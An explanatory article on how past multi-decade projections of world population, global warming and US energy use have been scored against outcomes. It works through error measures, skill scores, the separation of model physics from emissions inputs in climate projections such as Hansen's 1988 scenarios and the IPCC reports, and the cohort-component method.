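# How multi-decade projections in climate, population and energy turned out, and what that means for scoring long-range AI forecasts

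## What a long-range projection is and how it is scored

In *The Future Growth of World Population* (1958), the United Nations projected that 6.28 billion people would be alive in 2000. In 1998, the UN put the figure for 2000 at 6.06 billion, which made the earlier projection too high by 220 million people, or 3.6%. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an expert panel's review of population forecasting for the National Research Council, makes this comparison and notes that an error of about that size is no bigger than the possible undercount in some national censuses.

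Governments, international bodies and research groups have published projections like this one for decades, covering population, global temperature and energy. The target years for many of them have arrived, so anyone can check them. Forecasts about artificial intelligence that run to the middle of the century can't be checked yet, and the older fields are the nearest thing to a precedent for judging them. Checking an old projection takes more than the subtraction above, though, and the 1958 figure looks rather different after the remaining steps.

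### Projection, forecast and scenario

The National Research Council panel took its definitions from a standard dictionary of demography. A population *projection* is a calculation of how a population will develop if certain assumptions about births, deaths and migration hold. A *forecast* is a projection whose assumptions the author considers realistic, so the result is what the author expects to happen. Anyone who publishes a projection vouches for its arithmetic, but only a forecaster also vouches for its assumptions.

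A *scenario* is one set of assumptions among several, usually published without a probability. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, says that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Climate researchers feed a scenario of future emissions into a model, and the resulting temperature path is the projection. The projection therefore depends on assumptions about economies and technologies that may never come true, as *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also says.

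The US Energy Information Administration, which publishes long-range projections of American energy use, writes in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) that its projections describe what could happen under specific assumptions. It then compares the projections in past editions of the outlook with what happened.

In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1982) scored official population projections as forecasts, although their authors never promised that the numbers would come true. Official demographers, he wrote, "protect themselves by calling their work projections". He treated the numbers as forecasts because people use them that way and because the demographers put so little weight on the conditions. Some never stated their assumptions, others stated them only roughly, and a reader who tried to recompute the result would get stuck at the start.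 The high and low variants came with no indication of whether the chance that the outcome would fall between them was 50% or 99.9%, so readers fell back on the middle one.

Two years later Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, was more forgiving. He argued that no statistical agency can be held responsible for describing the future before it happens, so the agency is responsible for working out its assumptions and the user for treating the result as a forecast. That explains the cautious wording, but the projection should still be scored, because the user who carries the responsibility most needs to know how large the errors have been.

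*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) treats each old projection as a prediction conditional on its scenario and scores it in two ways. The first score compares the published temperatures with the measured ones, which is what a planner who relied on those temperatures needs. The second, a conditional score, tests the model alone by correcting for emissions and other inputs that turned out differently. A physicist deciding whether to keep the model needs this second score.

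Some scenarios were explicitly not offered as predictions and should not be scored as forecasts. In 1988 James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published three scenarios and described the middle one as perhaps the most plausible. The other two should not be counted as failed forecasts, because the team said that the high one must eventually overshoot reality and that the low one assumed a more drastic cut in emissions than most people had imagined.

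### From an old table to an error

Scoring starts with the number as first published. Agencies regularly reissue their projections, and each dated edition, or *vintage*, replaces the one before. The United Nations, for example, declared its 1958 world figures superseded in the preface to the next set. Its *World Population Totals for 1980–2050* shows the projection for 2000 changing from 6.28 billion in the 1958 report (which it dates to 1957) to 6.13 billion in 1963, 6.49 billion in 1968 and 6.12 billion in 1980. A scorer who mistook the 1980 figure for the 1958 one would report a 1% error over four decades, when the figure was projected only two decades ahead.

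The same table shows how much the measured error depends on which editions a scorer includes. The 1951 edition projected 3.28 billion people for 1980, and the 1954 edition projected 3.63 billion. The UN's editions of the early 1980s put the 1980 population at 4.45 billion, so the two earlier figures were too low by 26% and 18%. Neither edition ran as far as 2000, so a review of projections for 2000 leaves both out. The 3.6% error is correct, but it comes from the first edition that reached 2000, and the UN's projections from the early 1950s were much less accurate.

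The remedy is to set the inclusion rule before looking at the results. Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers published before the early 1990s that gave future global temperatures for at least two dates, along with future carbon dioxide levels. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections, and added the projections from the IPCC's first four assessment reports. When an old input series survived only as a printed graph, they read the values off it.

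The scorer must next match the projected quantity to a measured one, and the two often differ in small, awkward ways. Climate models report the temperature of the air just above the surface everywhere on the globe, while the observational records use air temperature over land and water temperature at sea. In model runs for 1970–2017, the mixed measure warms about 7% more slowly than air temperature alone, so the comparison makes the old models look slightly too warm. Hausfather and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no sea-surface figures from the old models. In energy, the EIA had to convert every price to 2012 dollars before comparing editions, and some of its series show a gap between history and projection because the agency has since changed how it converts renewable electricity into units of heat.

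The measured outcome can also be revised. UN yearbooks published between 1951 and 1996 changed the estimate of the world's 1950 population seventeen times, thirteen times upward and four times downward. A 1991 census in Nigeria cut the country's population estimates by almost 30%, which turned earlier projections into large overshoots. The panel scored the 1958 projection against a figure of 6.06 billion, which was itself an estimate made two years before the target date. If later counts had raised that figure by 1%, the error would have dropped from 3.6% to 2.6%. Hausfather and colleagues handled this problem by using five separate temperature records and carrying the differences between them through to the scores.

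A global temperature projection needs to run for enough years before scoring that the trend stands out from year-to-year variation. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because there were only ten years of observations to compare it with at the end of 2017.

### Bias, mean absolute error and skill

A projection's error is the projected value minus the actual value, usually given as a percentage of the actual value. There are two common ways to average the errors of many projections, and they can give very different results. *Bias* is the average of the signed errors, so overshoots and undershoots cancel out. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

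Take four invented countries:

| Country | Projected (millions) | Actual (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 100 | +10% |
| B | 45 | 50 | −10% |
| C | 21 | 20 | +5% |
| D | 9.5 | 10 | −5% |

The bias is zero because the four errors sum to zero, even though all four projections were wrong. The mean absolute error is 7.5%. The projected total was still about 3% too high, at 185.5 million against an actual 180 million, because the largest country has the most influence on the sum.

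Bias and mean absolute error also differ in real records. The National Research Council panel found that country projections to 2000 made in 1972 had a bias of 8% and a mean absolute error of 18%. Bias is the right measure for someone who wants to know whether forecasters lean in one direction, and perhaps to correct for it. A ministry planning schools in one country should look at the mean absolute error, because an opposite error in a neighbouring country's projection doesn't help it.

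Neither measure shows whether the projection was worth making. A 3.6% error is impressive if the quantity doubled in the meantime and poor if it hardly moved. Scorers therefore compare the projection with a *naive benchmark*, a simple rule that needs no expertise, such as "no change". The comparison gives a *skill score*:

skill score = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the benchmark)

A perfect projection scores 1. A projection as accurate as the benchmark scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

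The world's population reached 3 billion around 1960, so a 1958 forecast that assumed no change would have put the 2000 population at roughly 3 billion and missed by 3.06 billion. The UN's projection missed by 0.22 billion, so its skill score is 1 − (0.22 ÷ 3.06), or about 0.93. Hausfather and colleagues use the same kind of score for temperature projections, with "no warming" as the benchmark. They square the errors, average them and take the square root (the root-mean-square error), which gives large errors more weight.

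American energy use shows how a projection with a small error can score badly. Consumption stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, while the EIA repeatedly projected growth. If consumption had changed by 2%, a projection that missed by 5% would have a skill score of −1.5, because a forecast of "no change" would have missed by only 2%. Likewise, a high score may partly reflect a benchmark that was easy to beat. Any stated ranges or probabilities are scored separately, by whether outcomes fell within the ranges, or events occurred, as often as they should have.

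### Finding the part that failed

The error for a single year can hide larger errors. The UN's 1958 projection gave a world population of 4.22 billion for 1980, about 5% below the later estimate of 4.45 billion. It also projected an increase of 2.06 billion between 1980 and 2000, more than a quarter above the actual increase of about 1.6 billion. The first error offset much of the second, so the projection for 2000 was only slightly too high.

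This is why careful scorers examine each part of a projection separately. A population projection consists of a starting count plus assumed trends in fertility, mortality and migration, and each can be wrong on its own. All the UN projections for 2000 that the National Research Council panel examined were too high, which the panel attributed largely to fertility in several countries falling faster than expected during the 1990s. In climate projections, the main division is between the physics in the model and the emissions fed into it. Energy projections depend heavily on assumptions about law. The EIA's main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay the same and that tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, which the agency gives as one reason it underestimated renewable energy.

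Two projections with the same total error can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. One may have had a sound structure and a single wrong input, in which case a better input would have corrected the result. The other may have had two mistakes that happened to offset each other, and they may not do so next time.

### Why a hindcast is a weaker test

Modellers can test a model without waiting decades by starting it in, say, 1900, running it forward to the present and comparing the output with the historical record. This is called a *hindcast*, and it is a more common way to evaluate climate models than waiting to check their projections.

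Modellers already know the outcome when they run a hindcast. Every climate model contains processes too small for it to compute directly, such as the formation of individual clouds, so its builders represent them with adjustable numbers. They choose those numbers partly by looking at how well the model behaves. Hausfather and colleagues point out that a hindcast is therefore not always independent of the tuning. Similarly, a curve with five adjustable numbers can be fitted to any five points, so the fit is no evidence of where a sixth will fall. This makes a good hindcast harder to interpret than a bad one. If a model cannot reproduce the past even with tuning, there is little reason to trust its projections.

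A projection published in advance avoids this problem, because nobody can tune a model to temperatures that have not yet occurred. The climate projections of the 1970s are an unusually clear case. They showed future warming at a time when researchers thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the recent trend would have wrongly projected further cooling.

The drawback of the better test is delay. By the time the observations are in, researchers have long since replaced the model that made the projection, and Hausfather and colleagues describe virtually all the models they scored as operationally obsolete. A good score for a model from 1975 is evidence about the approach and physics it shares with its successors, but only indirect evidence about anything they have added.

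### Why these three fields can be scored

Most statements about the distant future are never scored. Keyfitz gave the examples of Max Weber on bureaucracy and Karl Marx on class struggle. It is hard to establish which of their statements count as forecasts, and harder still to agree on what happened afterwards. Population forecasts don't have this problem, because the forecaster gives a number for a date, which can be compared with a later census. Keyfitz compared 1,000 of them with their outcomes.

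Climate and energy projections can also be scored decades later, because they appear in dated editions with numerical values for particular years and public bodies keep measuring the same quantities. The EIA now releases a data file covering most of its projections since 2005, so scorers don't have to work from old graphs. Archives matter more here than in short-range forecasting, because the people who could explain a forty-year projection have usually retired or died by the time it can be checked.

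## Global warming projections and the separation of model from inputs

A warming projection can be wrong because of its assumed emissions or its physics, and two early IPCC reports provide an example of each. The 1990 report assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 418 parts per million (ppm) in 2016, when the measured level was 404, and it projected too much warming. The 1995 report assumed 405 ppm, which was almost exactly right, but the warming it projected was 28% too slow. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, attributes most of the 1990 error to the excess carbon dioxide and the 1995 error to the physics, including a model that was less sensitive to carbon dioxide than current estimates support.

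Modellers project temperature from emissions in several steps. They first work out how much of each gas will stay in the atmosphere, then convert those amounts into *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases add forcing by trapping heat, while aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, mostly reduce it by reflecting sunlight. The climate model then uses the total forcing to calculate how much the planet will warm.

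Hausfather and colleagues test this last step on its own. They argue that nobody can expect climate modellers to foresee emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. The drawback is that if modellers misjudge how long a gas stays in the air, and so project too much or too little forcing, the conditional score counts their scientific mistake as a wrong input.

### From forcing to warming

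The conditional score rests on a quantity called the *implied transient climate response*, or implied TCR:

implied TCR = F2x × ΔT ÷ ΔF

ΔT is the change in global temperature over the projection period, and ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing over the same period. F2x is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which Hausfather and colleagues fix at 3.7 W/m². Dividing ΔT by ΔF gives the warming per unit of forcing, and multiplying that by 3.7 gives the warming for a doubling, in degrees. "Transient" means that the ocean is still absorbing heat.

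Suppose a modeller projected 0.9°C of warming over thirty years, assuming forcing would rise by 1.8 W/m². The world actually warmed by 0.6°C, so the projection was 50% too high, but forcing rose by only 1.2 W/m².

- Model: 3.7 × 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 1.85°C
- Observations: 3.7 × 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 1.85°C

The model's response was exactly right, and the whole error came from the inputs. If forcing had risen by 1.8 W/m², the observed figure would have been 1.23°C and the error would have come from the model.

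Hausfather and colleagues fit a line to temperature against forcing for all the years of the projection, so the result depends less on the two end years. They leave out volcanic and solar forcing. A big eruption cuts forcing sharply, but temperature does not immediately respond in proportion, so including one would distort the slope.

The observed forcing is an estimate, mainly because scientists don't know exactly how much aerosols have cooled the planet. The team therefore paired each of 1,000 plausible forcing histories with each of the five temperature records, which made 5,000 versions of the observed response. They call a projection *consistent* with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two includes zero.

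### What the 17 projections scored

The main analysis covers 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including the 14 from early papers and those in the first three IPCC reports. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations on temperature alone, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent on implied transient climate response (TCR). The average skill score, measured against a benchmark of no change, was 0.69 for both measures.

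| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
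| IPCC, 1995 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Four more projections pass after the correction, but the average skill stays the same. Across all 17, the correction raised eight scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. It raises the score when a sound model received bad inputs and lowers it when a projection's errors had cancelled out.

The rise from 10 to 14 is also partly due to a looser test. Implied TCR includes uncertainty in forcing as well as temperature, so its intervals are wider and more likely to include zero. A 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe counts as consistent on implied TCR, although its skill could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94. The observations therefore did not rule out 14 of the 17 projections, which is weaker than confirming them.

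The test can still identify a bad model. S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider's 1971 projection failed on both measures because its model warmed far too little. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 evaluation, attributes this mainly to two omissions, including the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider noted the problem in 1975, and his 1981 recalculation with Starley Thompson was consistent on implied TCR.

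### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen's projection is the most disputed in the set. In June 1988 he told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure that human-caused warming was already under way. His team's paper, *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988), used one of the first modern climate models. The model divided the world into cells of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, with nine layers of atmosphere, and held the ocean's horizontal heat transport at present-day values.

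The team ran three scenarios. Emissions grew exponentially in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, while forcing stopped rising after 2000 in Scenario C. From 1988 to 2017, Scenario B, the middle one, projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing.

Those two percentages give a rough conditional score. The model produced 1.54 times the observed warming from 1.27 times the observed forcing, so it warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21). This agrees with the published scores, in which Scenario B's skill rises from 0.48 to 0.79. With perfect physics the projection would still have overshot by 27%, so the inputs account for about half of the error and the model for the rest. A 21% excess falls within the uncertainty, which is why Hausfather and colleagues call Scenario B consistent,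 but it is not negligible. The model's equilibrium sensitivity, its long-run warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 4.2°C, compared with a current best estimate of about 3°C.

Scenario B's forcing error came mostly from methane and from halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its carbon dioxide level for 2016 was close, at 401 ppm, 3 ppm below the measured level. RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, explains that Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It estimates that the excess CFCs roughly equal the entire overshoot in forcing, while the excess methane and nitrous oxide offset other human influences that the scenario left out. Most of the input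 error therefore came from a treaty that no improvement to the model's physics would have predicted.

The same post estimates what the model would have projected with the right forcing. It takes 20–30% off Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C per decade and gets 0.20–0.22°C, very close to the observed 0.19–0.21°C. This correction is slightly too large. If forcing was 20–30% too high, the trend should be divided by 1.2–1.3, which gives 0.22–0.23°C. The corrected model still projects slightly too much warming, as the ratio above also suggests.

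### The critics and the reply

On the thirtieth anniversary of Hansen's testimony, two scholars at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, attacked his record in *Thirty Years On, How Well Do Global Warming Predictions Stand Up?* (Michaels and Maue, 2018). They judged Scenario C the most accurate, arguing that surface temperature had not risen significantly since 2000 if one discounts the El Niño of 2015–16, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific that raised the global average. Temperatures, they argued, were therefore behaving as if the world had capped its carbon dioxide emissions eighteen years earlier. Since it had not, they concluded that the models must be too sensitive.

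They were right about the raw trend. From 1984 to 2017, NASA's temperature record shows warming of 0.19°C per decade, closer to Scenario C's 0.16°C than to Scenario B's 0.28°C. But discounting a warm period at the end of a short record will lower the trend. They also described the scenarios as if only carbon dioxide differed between them. Most of Scenario B's excess forcing came from other gases, including an important group that governments had restricted.

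Hausfather and colleagues cite the article and reply that differences in forcing largely explain the excess warming in Scenarios A and B. Scenario C's closeness to the observed trend also does not show that a less sensitive model was right. RealClimate puts the scenario's forcing about 40% below the real figure, so the model came close to the right temperature by responding too strongly.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made a narrower objection in the comments under Gavin Schmidt's post. He saw no point in faulting Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but he insisted that people should acknowledge that the forecast had predicted too much warming. He is right about the published temperatures. Someone who had planned around Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for more warming than had occurred by 2017, whatever the reason for the error.

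Eight more years of data have changed the comparison. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* (2017), a page that the blog updates every year, now includes temperatures up to 2025. The trends below are in °C per decade, with NASA's record as the observations:

| Period | Observed | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2017 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 1984–2025 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

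Scenario B's overshoot has shrunk from 47% to 26%, and the observed trend is now closer to it than to Scenario C. The earlier judgment that Scenario C fit best held for less than a decade. Scenario B is still too warm, by at least twice the stated uncertainty in either trend. The update also doesn't include a matching estimate of forcing to 2025, so it is unclear how much of the improvement reflects the model's accuracy.

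### The IPCC's projections

The first IPCC report also scores better after its inputs are corrected, with its skill rising from 0.63 on temperature to 0.86 on implied TCR. Its projected forcing grew 55% faster than the best estimate of what happened, partly because it assumed too much carbon dioxide and much faster growth in halocarbons than occurred. A temperature score of 0.63 corresponds to an overshoot of roughly 37%, and 1.37 ÷ 1.55 is about 0.88. The model therefore seems to have warmed about 12% too little per unit of forcing, which offset part of the error in its inputs.

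Hausfather compared the warming rates in successive reports with observations up to 2016:

| Report | Carbon dioxide projected for 2016 (measured: 404 ppm) | Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide | Error in warming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 418 ppm | 2.5°C | +17% |
| 1995 | 405 ppm | 2.5°C | −28% |
| 2001 | 406 ppm | 2.8°C | −14% |
| 2007 | about 406 ppm | 3.3°C | +8% |

The models in the 2013 report warmed 16% too fast. About 40% of that difference came from the mismatch between air and sea-surface temperatures, and without it the error falls to 9%. The errors in the series go in both directions, which is consistent with Hausfather and colleagues' conclusion that past models did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming.

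But these percentages make the later reports look better than they should. All but the 1995 figure, which starts in 1990, measure warming from 1970, so they include decades that had already passed when the reports came out. Most of the 2013 comparison is a hindcast. For the same reason, the 1990 projection is only 17% too warm here but about 37% too warm when scoring starts at publication.

The IPCC has since adopted the two-part test. Its figure *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, in the 2021 report, plots a selection of the same projections against time and against forcing. The temperatures run to 2020, but the forcing estimates stop in 2017. A conditional score takes longer to update than a temperature chart because somebody has to estimate the forcing again.

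Newer models have not always been better. RealClimate notes that some models in the generation from around 2021 are too sensitive to be consistent with observations. Its charts therefore show two averages, one of all the models and one of only those whose transient response lies between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, the range that the IPCC considers likely. The screened average may well be the better guide to the future, but its fit to past temperatures is weaker evidence of skill because the IPCC used observations to set the range. The model runs also used measured greenhouse gas levels up to 2014, so only eleven years of actual projection can be scored by the end of 2025.

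### Where the correction breaks down

Implied TCR works only if warming keeps pace with forcing, and in Scenario C it didn't. Forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, while the simulated climate was still responding to earlier increases. Dividing a moderate rise in temperature by a small rise in forcing gives a very high implied TCR, and Scenario C's skill drops from 0.66 to 0.28. Hausfather and colleagues present this as a limitation of the method, not a finding about the model.

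Scenario A has the opposite problem, because its forcing grew 97% too fast. When forcing climbs that quickly, the ocean's warming lags behind, which lowers the implied TCR. All three scenarios used the same model, so a measure that isolated the model's physics would give the same value for each. The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) recalculated the figures with a different statistical method and got 1.5°C for Scenario A, 1.9°C for Scenario B and 2.4°C for Scenario C. Scenario A's corrected score of 0.81 therefore partly reflects its unrealistic inputs. Hausfather and colleagues expect the method to be reliable when projected forcing grows at no more than about 1.3 times the observed rate. Scenario B just meets that condition, but the 1990 IPCC projection, at 1.55 times, does not.

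Aerosols cause a different problem because they affect the observed implied TCR, which every model has to match. Suppose greenhouse gases added 1.5 W/m² over a period in which the world warmed by 0.6°C. If aerosol cooling did not change, the observed implied TCR is 1.48°C. If aerosol cooling grew by 0.3 W/m², it is 1.85°C. A model with an implied TCR of 1.85°C would be 25% too sensitive in the first case and exactly right in the second. Using 1,000 forcing histories includes this uncertainty in the scores but can't remove it.

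#### Right temperatures from oversensitive models

Several projections from the 1970s got the temperature about right because their errors offset each other. In their models, the atmosphere adjusted to extra forcing at once, with no delay while the ocean warmed, so the temperature response was too strong. Most of them also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The clearest case is J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which has the second-highest temperature score of all 17, at 0.91, but fails on implied TCR.

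In a comment published with McKitrick's critique, the climate researcher Nic Lewis calculates that total forcing since 1970 has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. If so, an early model that included only carbon dioxide and matched both the observed carbon dioxide and the observed warming would have to be more than 50% too sensitive. In 2017 Hausfather had judged the omission of other forcings less serious, on the grounds that aerosol cooling had largely cancelled the warming from the other gases. They disagree mainly about the strength of aerosol cooling, which is the least certain part of the forcing.

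Many of these projections also assumed too much carbon dioxide, which made up for some of the gases they left out. John Sawyer of the UK Met Office expected 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the records show 0.51–0.56°C. He had assumed 375–400 ppm of carbon dioxide in 2000, but the actual level was 370 ppm. His projection scored 0.83 on both measures, though Gavin Schmidt calls the result somewhat fortuitous. The early projections are good evidence that carbon dioxide warms the planet at roughly the expected rate, but poor evidence that their details were right.

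#### Short records

McKitrick also objects to the treatment of natural variation. The Mount Pinatubo eruption cooled the world in the early 1990s, near the start of the period used to score Hansen's scenarios, which makes the later warming look steeper. When McKitrick removes the effects of eruptions and El Niño, the observed trend for 1988–2017 falls from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade, and Scenarios A and B and the 1990 IPCC projection are then significantly too warm.

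The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it isn't quite fair to Scenario B. It removes the real eruption from the observations but leaves the projection with the imaginary 1995 eruption that Hansen's team had included. By McKitrick's own test, the adjusted and unadjusted observed trends do not differ significantly.

He also has a more technical objection to the regression. Two series that both drift upwards can appear closely linked even if neither influences the other, and forcing is such a series. He argues that Hausfather and colleagues' estimates of implied TCR are therefore much less precise than they look. He instead compares yearly changes in temperature with yearly changes in forcing, and his 95% intervals for the observed response run from below zero to implausibly high values.

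This method discards most of the slow, cumulative warming that climate models project, as McKitrick partly concedes when he says it wipes out a lot of information. There is also a physical reason to expect forcing to raise temperature, unlike with two unrelated series that happen to drift together. Even so, his results are a good reason not to rely on small differences between scores. They are not evidence against the models, whose estimates still overlap with the observed ones. If he is right, thirty years of data can neither confirm nor refute a particular value of TCR.

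### Exxon's internal projections

Most of the projections above came from academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues (2023) scored projections that Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil had produced or reported, many of them in private, including one from 1982 that Exxon had modelled itself and marked as proprietary. Harvard Magazine's *Documenting Climate Change Deception* describes a set of 12 documents, including seven memos, from 1977 to 2003.

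*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) reports that most of the company's projections were consistent with later observations and at least as skilful as those of academic and government models. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable.

The result matters for scoring because it weakens the argument that academic modellers reached their numbers by telling funders or colleagues what they wanted to hear. An oil company had no obvious motive to exaggerate warming in its internal papers. The result adds less as a test of the physics, since Exxon's scientists used the same understanding of the climate as everyone else, and projections that share a theory tend to succeed or fail together.

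### Regional patterns

A model can get the global average right even if it projects too much warming in one place and too little in another. Regional patterns are therefore a harder test, and errors in emissions affect them less. If a model projects that the Arctic will warm faster than the rest of the world, assuming too much carbon dioxide will exaggerate the warming in both, but the Arctic will normally still warm faster in the projection.

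In 1989 Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan published a projection of how the two hemispheres would respond to a gradual rise in carbon dioxide. In their projection, the northern hemisphere warmed faster, especially at high latitudes, while the ocean around Antarctica warmed slowly because its waters mix to great depths. Stouffer and Manabe compared the projection with observations in 2017 and found that the broad pattern matched. They were evaluating their own work, but the pattern is distinctive enough that a model that warmed everywhere at the same rate could not have matched it.

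Projections of more detailed patterns have been less accurate. Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that the south-eastern United States and the Midwest would warm more than average in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Michaels and Maue point out that no such regional spike appeared. The excess forcing in his scenarios does not explain this error, because he was predicting how those regions would compare with the average.

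The failure in the tropical Pacific is more serious because current models share it. The eastern Pacific has warmed much less in recent decades than most models project, and the models reproduce the overall pattern of tropical sea-surface temperatures poorly. That pattern affects clouds and the amount of heat that escapes to space, which changes how much the whole planet warms for a given energy imbalance over years to decades. The 2013 IPCC models warmed too much partly because they did not reproduce natural variation, mainly in the Pacific. If the eastern Pacific starts to warm faster, the observed implied TCR could rise, and a model that now looks too sensitive would score better even if it had not changed.

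## Population projections and the sources of their errors

A population changes by exactly births minus deaths plus net migration (arrivals minus departures). Barring arithmetic mistakes, every error in a population projection therefore comes from the starting count or from the assumed rates of birth, death and migration. A climate model, by contrast, can get the physics wrong even when its inputs are right.

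### The cohort-component method

The UN and many national statistical offices project population with the *cohort-component method*. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are fertility, mortality and migration. Nico Keilman's *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (1998) describes the UN's version. The forecaster divides the starting population by sex and five-year age group and applies assumed death rates, birth rates and net migration to each group for five years. The survivors move up one age group, the new births fill the youngest one, and the forecaster repeats the step until the projection reaches its target year.

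Here is one step of a population projection for an invented country, using twenty-year age groups. In this simplified example, women make up half of each group and everyone dies by 80. The figures are in thousands.

| Age | Start | Over the next twenty years | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 300 | 150 women aged 20–39 have two children each, and 98% of the children survive | 294 |
| 20–39 | 300 | 98% of the 300 people aged 0–19 survive, and 6 net migrants arrive | 300 |
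| 40–59 | 200 | 95% of the 300 people aged 20–39 survive | 285 |
| 60–79 | 100 | 80% of the 200 people aged 40–59 survive | 160 |
| Total | 900 | | 1,039 |

Errors in fertility and survival assumptions affect different age groups. If the forecaster had assumed 2.5 children per woman, the projection would have been 25% too high for people under 20, correct for every other age group, and 7% too high overall. If the forecaster had instead expected only 70% of the 40–59 group to survive, the projection would have been 12.5% too low for people aged 60–79, but only 2% too low overall.

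A mistake in the starting count can grow over time. If the country had counted 330,000 people aged 20–39 when there were only 300,000, the total would have been 3.3% too high at the start and 5.6% too high twenty years later. The error would have grown because the projection would also have included births to the 30,000 extra people.

### What the National Research Council found

The UN projections made between 1958 and the late 1990s missed the world's population in 2000 by 2.8% on average, according to the National Research Council panel. The errors ranged from 1% in the 1996 projection to 7% in the 1968 projection.

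Projections for individual countries were much less accurate. The panel's appendix, *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000), scores nine sets published by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau between 1972 and 1994. The mean absolute error was 4.8% after five years and 17% after thirty. After ten years, the projections for eight countries in ten were within 10% of the later estimate. After thirty years, one projection in ten was more than 30% too high, and one in ten was more than 20% too low.

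The appendix also includes a naive benchmark in which each country's population keeps growing at the rate of the previous five years. The benchmark starts from the correct population, so it is fair to compare it only with projections that have been corrected for their starting errors. The skill scores in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it.

| Horizon | Mean absolute error | Error after correcting the starting count | Error of the benchmark | Skill score |
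|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.08 |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.12 |
| 15 years | 9.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 0.20 |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 0.28 |
| 25 years | 14.2% | 12.6% | 18.9% | 0.33 |
| 30 years | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 0.31 |

Demographers' projections were barely more accurate at five years than a simple benchmark that assumed constant growth rates, but at twenty-five years their errors were a third smaller than the benchmark's. This makes sense because demographers mainly add the expectation that growth rates will change, and such changes take decades to have much effect on total population. The benchmark also has an unfair advantage because it uses the UN's 1998 estimates of earlier growth rates, which forecasters in the 1970s did not have. Against the easier benchmark of no change in population, the projections' skill score is 0.74 at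 five years and 0.62 at thirty.

Projections improved early on and then largely stopped improving. Keyfitz found that the UN's growth-rate forecasts from the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s. The panel compared later projections over equal horizons and found only weak signs of further progress. Khan and Lutz (2008), in *How well did past UN population projections anticipate demographic trends*, reached a similar result for six Southeast Asian countries. In those countries, errors in the starting data generally shrank as statistics improved, but errors in the assumed trends did not.

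### Why the world total did better

Overshoots and undershoots in individual countries offset each other in the UN's world total, which reduces its error. The total also depends heavily on a few very large countries, which demographers project with special care. Countries with at least 100 million people held about 60% of the world's population. In projections twenty years ahead, the mean absolute error was 4% for these countries and 19% for those with fewer than a million people.

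Migration causes large errors in projections for individual countries but none in the world total, because someone who leaves one country arrives in another. In the Middle East and North Africa, where large numbers of workers moved to the oil states, 25-year projections were off by almost 25% on average.

Populations also turn over slowly. Most people alive today will still be alive in three decades, so census officials could already have counted a large share of the people in a thirty-year projection. The World Bank expected about half of the people alive in 1998 to be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the world's population.

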